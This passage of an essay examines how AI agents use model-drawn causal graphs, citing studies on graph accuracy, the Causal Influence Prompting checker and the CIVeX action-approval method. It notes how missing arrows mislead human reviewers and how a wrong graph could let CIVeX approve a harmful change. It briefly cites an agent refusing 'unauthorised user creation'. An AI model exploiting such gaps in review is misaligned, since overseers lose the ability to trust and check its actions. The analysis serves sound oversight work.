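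There is evidence that excluding language models makes causal graphs less accurate. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that adding input from a language model raised the average F1 score of one data-driven method from 0.60 to 0.70, and of another from 0.64 to 0.71. Using the language model alone scored 0.48. This supports using models together with data, but it doesn't resolve Zheng and colleagues' objection, because a graph can be more accurate on average while the reasons for any particular arrow are harder to trace.

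The proposal also fits agents' diagrams only partly. There is usually no dataset for inferring the causes and effects in a single user's request, so the arrows have to come from background knowledge. It is still possible to record the source of each arrow.

### A graph to act on and a graph to rely on

Despite its faults, the script diagram may have helped the agent to refuse, because it put the words "unauthorised user creation" in the prompt. But the missing arrow from the instruction would mislead a reviewer who used the diagram to work out what the agent responds to.

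Different errors matter for these two uses. Xu and Fu introduced one error at a time into correct graphs, with which the model's accuracy had been 85 per cent. Removing an arrow lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, adding a false one by 8.2 and reversing one by 11.8. For a reviewer, however, a missing arrow is usually worse than an extra one. A model-drawn graph can therefore be good enough to prompt with and still be unsafe to draw conclusions from. The checker in Causal Influence Prompting can't identify such graphs, because it tests a graph's form and not whether its arrows are correct.

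The language model fills in the utility nodes with its own account of what the agent should aim for, not with what training rewarded. The incentive tests would therefore describe an agent that follows its prompt perfectly, rather than the one that is running. An engineer can test whether the real agent uses the diagram by altering an arrow or a node and checking whether the agent's action changes.

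*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) uses the graph more strictly. Before an agent changes anything, software uses a graph fixed in advance to check whether past records are enough to estimate the action's effect. In one example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database to speed it up. The graph shows that query and write volumes affect both the choice to add an index and the speed. The software adjusts for both volumes, estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85, and approves the action. If the graph included an unmeasured common cause, the software would request an experiment if the action required few resources and was reversible, and would otherwise withhold approval.

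CIVeX approved no harmful actions in 1,890 simulated cases. When Claude Opus made the same judgements by reasoning in text, it achieved only 74 per cent of CIVeX's utility in the cases with strong hidden causes. Rovai also proves a limit on the probability of approving a harmful action, but the proof assumes that the graph is correct, as it was in the simulation. If a language model had drawn the graph and left out the volume of queries, CIVeX could have approved a harmful change based on a precise estimate.

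A reviewer can still use a model's diagram as a first draft. The reviewer can check the arrows from prompts and tools against the code and the logs, but needs data or an expert's judgement to check arrows that describe the outside world. In Zhao's terms, an arrow supported only by the model's output is "inferred". The reviewer also has to look for arrows and nodes that the model left out, such as the user's permission in the script example, because checking the arrows already drawn won't reveal them.
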